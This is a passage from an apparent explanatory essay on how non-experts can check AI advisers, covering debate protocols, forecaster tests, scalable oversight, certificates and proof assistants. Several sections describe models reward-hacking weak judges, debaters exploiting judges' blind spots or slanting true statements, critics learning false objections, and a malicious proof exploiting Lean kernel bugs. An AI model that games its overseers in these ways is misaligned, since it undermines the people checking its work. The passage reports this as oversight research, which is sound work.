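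Models also grade answers from similar models leniently. Goel and colleagues had one model, Qwen2.5-72B, grade other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41). A reviewer who asks one model to check another's answer faces the same bias if the two models are similar.

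Voting can still help a reviewer who doesn't know which model is best. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, which Manrique and colleagues take as evidence that voting doesn't help. But the average model scored about 75 per cent, so such a reviewer would do better to follow the vote than to pick a model at random.

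A reviewer might try to choose models likely to make different mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family of related models a single vote, which helps if related models share more errors than unrelated ones. The evidence on that is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, but Manrique and colleagues found that models resembled those of similar ability more than those from the same company.

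Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way to predict which models will make the same mistakes without using an answer key. They collected 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' text together, after adjusting for character frequencies. They then gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions. The pairs whose text shared the least structure had about half as much excess shared error as the pairs whose text shared the most. Differences in the meaning of the responses were almost useless for predicting shared error. Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing models this way makes a group more accurate.

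Making a group of advisers more diverse has a drawback if it means including worse ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier models, the effective number of models doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 and the vote's accuracy rose from 90 to 91.5 per cent, but GPT, Claude and Grok together achieved 93.3 per cent without the small models.

### Testing forecasters against each other

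If advisers give probabilities, a reviewer can learn from their disagreements once she knows the outcomes. A single forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test by choosing forecasts cleverly. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) shows that this becomes much harder when there is a second forecaster for comparison.

Their *cross-calibration* test groups the cases by what all the forecasters predicted. One group might contain every month in which one forecaster gave a 40 per cent chance of rising unemployment and another gave 30 per cent. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40 and 30 per cent of those months, so given enough months, at least one forecaster will fail the test. Telling the two figures apart with reasonable confidence takes about 350 such months, so the test suits daily forecasts better than monthly ones.

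A forecaster who always says 50 per cent in a place where it rains every other day passes an ordinary calibration test. But she fails the cross-calibration test, which groups days by both forecasters' forecasts, because it always rains on the days when her better-informed rival says 100 per cent.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside her will fail unless the true probabilities belong to a set that is small in a technical sense. To pass, the ignorant forecaster must eventually stay close to the informed one's forecasts, although both announce them at the same time. A set that is small in this sense isn't necessarily improbable, however, and an ignorant forecaster who happens to guess the right theory will pass.

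Olszewski and Sandroni reach a much gloomier result in *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009). In their set-up, every expert announces the probabilities of all future events before any data arrive. If none of the experts knows anything, they can independently produce false theories that will probably all pass, however events turn out. This is true even though the tester has the advantage of comparing complete theories instead of one forecast at a time.

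The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about who is being tested and what the test must guarantee. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a group with no informed expert and a test that must rarely reject the truth. Feinberg and Stewart assume for their main result that one forecaster is informed. For a group with no informed forecaster, they use a stricter test that drops the requirement to rarely reject the truth.

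| Is anyone informed? | Must the test pass informed experts? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ignorant forecasters fail, with few exceptions |
| No | Yes | Ignorant forecasters can all pass |
| No | No | At most one ignorant forecaster passes, with few exceptions |

"Few exceptions" has the same technical meaning in both rows, but a reviewer usually doesn't know which row applies to her case. If two advisers disagree often and one keeps passing her checks, she has a good reason to prefer that one, although it may only be better at bluffing.

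Feinberg and Stewart also assume that the forecasters don't coordinate their random choices. Forecasters who coordinate can act as a single forecaster and all pass the test. Copies of one AI model could do this without deliberate coordination, since forecasters who always give the same figure never produce a disagreement to test.

### Weighting advisers by their results

A reviewer with many decisions to make can use outcomes to decide whom to follow, even if none of her advisers is especially good. Computer scientists call this problem *prediction with expert advice*. One standard rule for N advisers and T yes-or-no questions works as follows:

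1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. For each question, pick an adviser at random, with chances in proportion to the weights, and follow that adviser's answer.
3. After learning the outcome, multiply the weight of every adviser who was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. Leave the other weights alone.

With η = √(8 ln N ÷ T), the reviewer's expected number of mistakes is at most:

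the best adviser's mistakes + √(T × ln N ÷ 2)

The second term bounds her *regret*, the number of extra mistakes she makes compared with following the best adviser from the start. For five advisers and 1,000 questions, the bound is about 28. Each mistake then reduces an adviser's weight by about 11 per cent, so an adviser that has made ten more mistakes than another has about a third of the other's weight.

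The bound holds because the reviewer is likely to make a mistake only when advisers with much of the total weight are wrong, and the total then shrinks. The total can't fall below the best adviser's weight, which shrinks only when that adviser is wrong, so the reviewer can't keep making mistakes unless the best adviser does too.

This argument doesn't require the advisers to be independent, honest or calibrated. It holds even if an opponent who knows the rule chooses the questions and the answers, as long as the opponent can't predict the random picks. But the rule only guarantees that the reviewer will do nearly as well as the best adviser, so if all five advisers make the same mistake, the reviewer will make it too.

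The rule's guarantee is also weak over a short series of questions. On the 305 questions about Colombian law, the best model made 29 mistakes and the majority vote made 48. If the reviewer starts with no idea which of the 15 models is best, the rule guarantees an expected total of at most about 49 mistakes, hardly different from the vote. With ten times as many questions and the same error rates, it guarantees at most about 354, while the vote would make 479.

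Without outcomes, the weights never change and the reviewer is picking advisers at random. A hospital that treats thousands of patients and follows them up could use the rule to weight its advisers. But a patient choosing between tablets and an infusion decides only once, and she learns the outcome too late for it to help her choose an adviser.

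## Letting advisers argue before the reviewer

A patient whose advisers disagree can ask them to argue in front of her. Suppose one recommends the tablets and the other the infusion. The second says the tablets react badly with her blood thinner. The first replies that she stopped taking the blood thinner in March, and the second answers that she started again in June. The patient can settle this point without knowing any pharmacology, because she knows whether she took the blood thinner this morning.

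If she did start again, the first adviser has to give a new reply or lose the argument. She doesn't have to check whether the reaction is real, because an adviser who knew it wasn't would have said so instead of arguing about dates.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this arrangement, called *debate*, as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a model state their answers, which may be the same, and take turns making short statements. A person, called the judge, decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Training then rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Unlike Goldman's novice, who infers from the advisers' performance which of them knows more, the judge decides the last point in the debate herself.

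In the debate game designed by Irving and colleagues, an adviser that has to abandon a point loses, whereas a lawyer in court can lose one argument out of ten and still win the case. This rule lets the debate follow a single line of argument and stay short. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave for experiments to test.

### Narrowing a claim to one step

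Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose an adviser, Alice, claims there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, and her opponent, Bob, knows there are 25. The judge can tell whether one small number is prime but doesn't have time to check a hundred.

She asks Alice to count each half separately, and Alice says 15 for the first half and 11 for the second. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob says which one. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until one number is left.

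| Numbers in dispute | Primes according to Alice | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

Since 99 is 9 × 11, Bob wins. The judge has done some addition and checked one number. Each extra round doubles the range she can handle, so 30 rounds are enough for a billion numbers. If Alice had given the true count and split it correctly, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

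### What debate can settle in theory

Complexity theory gives a way to compare debate with other arrangements. It treats the judge as a computer program, H, that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, *q*. The table shows which yes-or-no questions H can answer under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | The answer is "yes" if | Class of questions |
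|---|---|---|
| The judge works alone | H(*q*) accepts | P |
| One adviser gives her a written proof | there is an *x* for which H(*q*, *x*) accepts | NP |
| Alice makes a statement and Bob replies | there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts | Σ₂P |
| They alternate for a polynomial number of rounds | there is an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, there is an *x*₂, and so on, for which H accepts | PSPACE |

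PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It is almost certainly far larger than NP. (A single adviser can also get beyond NP if the judge may ask it random questions instead of reading a fixed proof.)

The proof is short because any PSPACE question can be written in the form shown in the last row. Alice chooses each "there is" and Bob chooses each "for every", so if both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is "yes". Similarly, a beginner who can't tell whether the first player has a winning position in Go can still watch two perfect players finish the game, check that they follow the rules, and count the score.

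The theorem assumes that both advisers play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes in her small task. The question must also break down into steps she can check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small test with a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when two opponents took turns choosing them, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit. Accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent if the opponent arguing for the wrong digit didn't have to name it at the start. A reviewer should therefore make each adviser commit to an answer before the argument begins.

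### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the count is wrong. Advisers with limited computing power may not know where an error is, and a liar can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, one that both sides know contains a flaw neither can find. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false claim that a number is prime. Suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false. To tell which one, he would have to find the factor,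 which no published method can do in a reasonable time. He has to guess, and within a few rounds he will almost certainly pick a range without a factor and lose.

An earlier solution was to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the argument short by changing what Bob does:

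1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob states how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked until it is small enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains only if Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she claimed, and the larger the error, the more she gains. In the example, Bob can give each range a 10 per cent chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range that doesn't contain it, where Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too high. If they split that range into ten, his estimate for each part will be only about one point too high, and the error keeps shrinking with each further split, so Alice no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

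Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can match any dishonest Alice on average, using not much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can win if she can answer every smaller question that comes up and her argument is *stable*, which means that small errors in the smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

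An argument that needs all five of its premises has a ρ of 5, because a 1 per cent risk in each can add up to a 5 per cent risk in the conclusion. An argument from a two-thirds majority of published studies has a ρ of about 4, however many studies there are. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol errs by rejecting it rather than by accepting a false one.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Bob may lose on a particular one. The bound on his computing effort grows at least eightfold with each smaller claim Alice adds to a step, so she can offer only a few at a time. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

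Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler protocol for the same kinds of question in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of her smaller claims to dispute. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her, and lists 66 of them. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support her, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of those with a random pick. Ten random picks would catch her about 95 per cent of the time. If she lists only 50 papers, a single one that doesn't support her could overturn her claim. Bob would have to check them all, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive.

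This protocol works on each question, not just on average, and honesty is each adviser's best strategy whatever the other does. But it may need many repetitions. If the claim about each paper rests on a similar majority, and so does each claim below that, Bob may have only a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim in one debate. Catching Alice 95 per cent of the time would then take about 190 debates, which is still far fewer than the roughly 970,000 claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without assuming something about how people judge.

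Much expert advice isn't like this. An oncologist's argument may depend on every one of its premises, and then picking premises at random to check is no quicker than checking them all.

### Experiments with hidden evidence

In early experiments, one or two short rounds of debate did not help people answer hard questions about stories they hadn't read. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge saw a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story. The debaters had read it and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

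For comparison, other sessions used *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argued for one of the two answers, chosen at random, and the judge could question the adviser. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter.

The reasons for the errors may matter more than the ten-point gap. The honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation in 46 per cent of the mistaken debates, while the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52 per cent of the mistaken consultancies. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilful advisers would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. But when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate and consultancy did not differ in accuracy.

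*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) supported the prediction in experiments where language models argued about passages the judges could not see. Judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. When a single consultant advised them instead, judges did worse with a stronger consultant because they agreed with it more often.

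In both experiments, the judges could have understood the text but didn't have it, so debate could help simply by showing them the right quotation. A patient can usually download the trial report but can't assess it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested something closer to her situation, using mathematics, programming and logic problems with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

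A consultant assigned a random answer to defend is also a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy, but a chat system doesn't normally choose at random which answer to defend.

### Debating what people already believe

Reviewers often start with an opinion, which may be wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 with the help of a debate or a single AI adviser. Debate made them more accurate and better calibrated than the single adviser did, even if they held strong beliefs beforehand.

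Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy, and then chose again.

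| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is larger than chance would easily explain, but it probably overstates the benefit, because people who forgot their first answer and guessed again between the two statements would have scored about 50 per cent. Comparing the final scores for debate and consultancy is fairer. They differ by nine points, but the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so chance could account for the gap.

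The panels did best, although Carro and colleagues formed them afterwards by combining answers that people had given separately. When other participants discussed the debate in a group, their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0 per cent to 62.2 per cent. Someone organising a panel of reviewers should therefore collect their votes before they talk.

Confident answers were also more often correct. Across all the people who judged the same statement before and after a debate, 61.3 per cent of final answers were correct, compared with 74.0 per cent of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A reviewer could act on a debate only when it leaves her confident, and otherwise look for another check.

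AI judges mostly did not benefit from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debate.

Panels of AI judges were even less reliable when every member was a copy of the same model. Carro and colleagues told some members to start from a true belief and others from a false one. In panels of three, a member who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while one who alone held the wrong answer gave it up only 17.7 per cent of the time. Making the panel agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven drawn from different models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but those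 judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not account for the whole gain.

### A critic instead of an opponent

A reviewer can get some of the benefit of debate by asking a second AI system to look for flaws in one adviser's answer. In earlier research, such critiques helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested critics on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it considered wrong. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with a critic than with the proposer alone. In those three, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to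 10 percentage points, and the false rejection rate hardly changed.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less itself once the critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a reviewer can still ask for objections she can test, such as "this program fails when the list is empty" rather than "this program is unreliable."

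Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit without the further exchanges. This may be different during training, when a model can learn to expect criticism. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model's verdicts to train a model to solve mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model's solutions fooled the weaker model increasingly often, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic trained alongside it, its accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers instead of the weaker model's verdicts produced 77.3 per cent.

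In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain difficult errors. In a similar experiment by another group, the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

These results come from judges only somewhat weaker than the models they supervised. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often supervision succeeds as the gap widens, measured in Elo ratings, which are used to compare the strength of chess players. In its setup, each trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then supervises the next. With a gap of 400 points, supervision succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent of the time in three other games. The games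 define success differently, so their rates are only roughly comparable, but all the rates fell further for stronger systems.

### Exploiting the judge's weaknesses

An adviser that knows which mistakes its judge tends to make can steer the argument towards them. Irving and colleagues worried about this from the start, since people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If both advisers know that a premise is true but the judge is sure it's false, the honest adviser may be unable to win.

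In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims to people who had little confidence in their own answers. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth, and a non-expert reviewer seldom is. But nobody argued the other side in those conversations, so they don't show whether an honest opponent could have refuted the false claims.

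In training, a judge's mistakes can also multiply. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who have to learn the truth from a judge's verdicts. They prove that on some problems, debaters would make *d* mistakes in total with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts raise the total at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add little more than *k* mistakes in the long run. The *d* × *k* result is a worst case, and nobody knows how close real training comes to it. In some other cases, debaters who cooperate learn the truth after a fixed number of mistakes, while debaters who oppose each other can never learn it.

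The usual reply is to use several judges, on the theory that an argument designed to exploit one judge's blind spot will fail with the others. The votes in Carro and colleagues' experiment fit this theory, but their debaters weren't trying to exploit particular judges. A panel also can't correct a weakness that all its members share. Irving and colleagues suggest finding out which questions people judge badly and not relying on debate for those.

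### Right verdicts and misleading impressions

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can mislead. Suppose the adviser arguing for the tablets makes only true statements but takes all its examples of successful drugs from one company. The patient rightly chooses the tablets but leaves with too high an opinion of that company, which may affect her next decision.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a mathematical version of this problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. A debater usually has many ways to win, so it can choose, frame and order true statements to serve a second aim as well. In their model, the debater biases its estimates in each round by too little to lose the debate. The information it passes to the judge this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

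Holland and colleagues propose having the opponent look for a consistent bias over several rounds instead of checking each statement separately. This narrows the debater's options but makes more work for the judge, and it limits only the strategy they studied. The patient could similarly ask the other adviser what the examples have in common.

### Is it better than trusting the adviser?

A reviewer can always skip the debate and accept her adviser's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues compared this policy with two ways of consulting GPT-3.5. They gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, chosen so that the model's initial answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

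| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before using the model | 55% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model's own answers | 75% |

Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but didn't clearly improve their overall accuracy. It also made their stated probabilities less accurate. They would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answer every time.

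Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the more encouraging trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a model scored higher than either the model alone or people without it. On the exam questions, participants did worse when they had more than one exchange with the model. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but it also fits a strategy of answering the questions you know and copying the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can.

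Suppose a judge picks the right side of a debate 84 per cent of the time, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, whichever side her usual adviser is on. If that adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, a verdict in its favour raises the chance that it is right to 98 per cent, and a verdict against it lowers the chance to 63 per cent. The adviser is still more likely to be right than wrong after losing the debate, so if wrongly accepting its advice is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the judge should follow the advice whatever the verdict. The debate should change her decision only if the adviser is less accurate than she is, or if wrongly accepting its advice does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it.

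Experiments in which the consultant is wrong half the time can't reveal this problem, because trusting that consultant is no better than guessing. The people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment used a model that is now very old, and they read one argument for each side with no replies, so a full debate between current models might help more. But current models are also right more often, which makes them harder to improve on.

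Debate may be more useful in training, which is what Irving and colleagues designed it for. The trained model can then answer without a debate for the user to judge. In the mathematics experiment, the critic improved the model's answers even though the judge was weaker than the model. A patient who asked such a model about her tablets might get better advice, but she would still have to decide whether to accept it.

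## Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

A reviewer can confirm some answers that she could not have found herself. Suppose an adviser claims that 1,022,117 is not a prime number. To check this on her own, she might divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would not find a factor until the 169th. If the adviser tells her that the number is 1,009 × 1,013, she only has to do one multiplication. She doesn't need to know how the adviser found the factors, how often it has been wrong before, or whether it is trying to deceive her.

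The two factors are a *certificate*, which is material supplied with an answer that lets someone check the answer without having to find it themselves. Certificates save more work as problems get bigger. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but recovering the primes from their product is the task Bob could not do in the debate about a 600-digit number.

Computer scientists use the name *NP* for the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this number have a factor below 5,000?" is in NP, because the factor is the certificate. So is "Can the hospital fill every shift next month without breaking the rules on rest?", because anyone can check a finished rota against the rules. (In theory, debate reaches the much larger class PSPACE.)

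The definition covers only "yes" answers. If the adviser reports that no legal rota exists, it has no rota to show, and nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that works for every such case. Claims that an option is the best one are hard to check for the same reason, as in the maze example, where the model drew the path to only one of three exits.

A reviewer who accepts only certified answers will never accept a wrong one, as long as she checks the certificates correctly. But she will also reject any correct answer for which the adviser can't produce a certificate.

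Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly. AI has started to change estimates of how slow the methods for solving them must be. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve one such problem. Faster methods would help advisers find answers but would not change the work a reviewer does to check a certificate.

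### Testing a matrix product with coin tosses

Sometimes a reviewer can test an answer without any certificate. Suppose an adviser multiplies two matrices, A and B, which are square grids of numbers with n rows and n columns, and reports the product C. Freivalds' check, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, works as follows:

1. Toss a coin n times to get a column of n zeros and ones, called r.
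2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r and compare the result with A(Br).

If C is the product of A and B, the two columns always match. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the adviser reports 51 instead of 50. The coin tosses have four possible results.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
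|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | The error passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | The error passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | The reviewer catches it |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | The reviewer catches it |

A wrong product of any size passes a round at most half the time. Let D be the difference between AB and C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The i-th number in the column Dr is this entry times the j-th coin toss, plus a sum that depends only on the other tosses. Suppose the j-th coin is tossed last. The sum is already fixed by then, so a 0 and a 1 give two different totals. At most one of these totals can be zero, and C passes only if the total is zero.

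After 20 independent rounds, the chance that a wrong product has passed them all is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the textbook method takes n³ multiplications, while each round of the check takes about 3n². For matrices with 10,000 rows, the textbook method takes a trillion multiplications and all 20 rounds of the check take 6 billion, about 167 times fewer. Below 60 rows, multiplying again would be quicker than running all 20 rounds. Each round depends on every entry of C, so it has at least an even chance of catching a single wrong entry among a million, whereas recomputing one entry at random would catch it one time in a million.

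The coin tosses must be hidden from the adviser until it reports C. In the small example, an adviser that could predict r = (1, 0) could put anything in the second column and still pass the check.

People also make slips when they do the arithmetic by hand. Zhang and colleagues point out that each extra round makes a false claim more likely to be caught but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a reviewer makes a slip in 1 per cent of rounds and each slip produces a mismatch, she will reject a correct product 18 per cent of the time over 20 rounds. Over five rounds she would reject it only 5 per cent of the time, but a wrong product could get through 3 per cent of the time. She can avoid most of this trade-off by letting a computer do the arithmetic.

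### A counterexample that anyone can check

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra. He had found it with the AI model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao explains the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new.

The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how much it stretches or squashes space near each point. If it is never zero, different inputs that are close enough together have different outputs. According to the conjecture, inputs that are far apart must then have different outputs too, so it is possible to work back from an output to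 its input.

The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To confirm it, a reviewer computes two things. The first is the Jacobian determinant. She differentiates each of the three formulas with respect to x, y and z, arranges the nine results in a grid and takes the determinant. All the terms containing x, y or z cancel, leaving −2.

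She also has to put in these three inputs and confirm that they have the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

For the second input, xy is −3/2, so u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The rest is similar arithmetic, and any two of the inputs would be enough to refute the conjecture.

The determinant takes more algebra, but a few lines of code can compute it, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes such code. A reviewer who can only do arithmetic could instead compute the determinant at randomly chosen points, an approach similar to Freivalds' check. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it weren't always −2, the chance of getting −2 would be at most 18 in a million when x, y and z are random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000.

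Tao describes the map as extremely quick to verify but difficult to find. More than a thousand coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians could accept the counterexample before anyone had explained geometrically why it works. Tao's post goes on to give that explanation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed the counterexample with a proof assistant on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

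### Proof assistants

Few mathematical claims have a certificate as short as this one. Most rest on long proofs, and expert readers miss errors. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists more than 20 reports of mistakes in published proofs. In one report, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 51 reviews by one careful mathematician and judged that a third of the reviewed papers contained an error.

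A *proof assistant* is a program that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, of which Lean is now the best known. Lean's tools for writing proofs are large and complicated, but a reader doesn't have to trust them, because a small program called the *kernel* checks everything they produce. It checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems by fixed logical rules. The kernel checks an AI system's proof in the same way, so it doesn't matter if the system found the proof by guessing.

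The kernel can't tell whether the theorem is the one people wanted. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the reader still has to check three things:

1. The formal statement expresses the intended claim.
2. The definitions it uses mean what they appear to mean, and so do the definitions behind those.
3. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean can list the axioms, and the list also reveals any step that the author left unproved.

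The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a stricter procedure for them. First, someone trustworthy writes the theorem statement in a separate file and leaves the proof blank. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submitted theorem matches this statement exactly, including every definition the statement depends on, and checks the proof with several kernels written by different people.

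Even this procedure has failed. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* disclosed a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including a contradiction. Comparator didn't prevent it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a bogus result about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of the main independent one. The proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two kernels.

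These bugs are a reason to check proofs with several up-to-date kernels, but proof assistants are still less fallible than human readers. Someone had to construct the proof specifically to exploit the bugs, and the developers fixed them quickly. Anyone can also run an old proof through the repaired kernels, whereas refereeing everything again after finding a new mistake in human refereeing would take a lot of work.

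### Why length stops mattering

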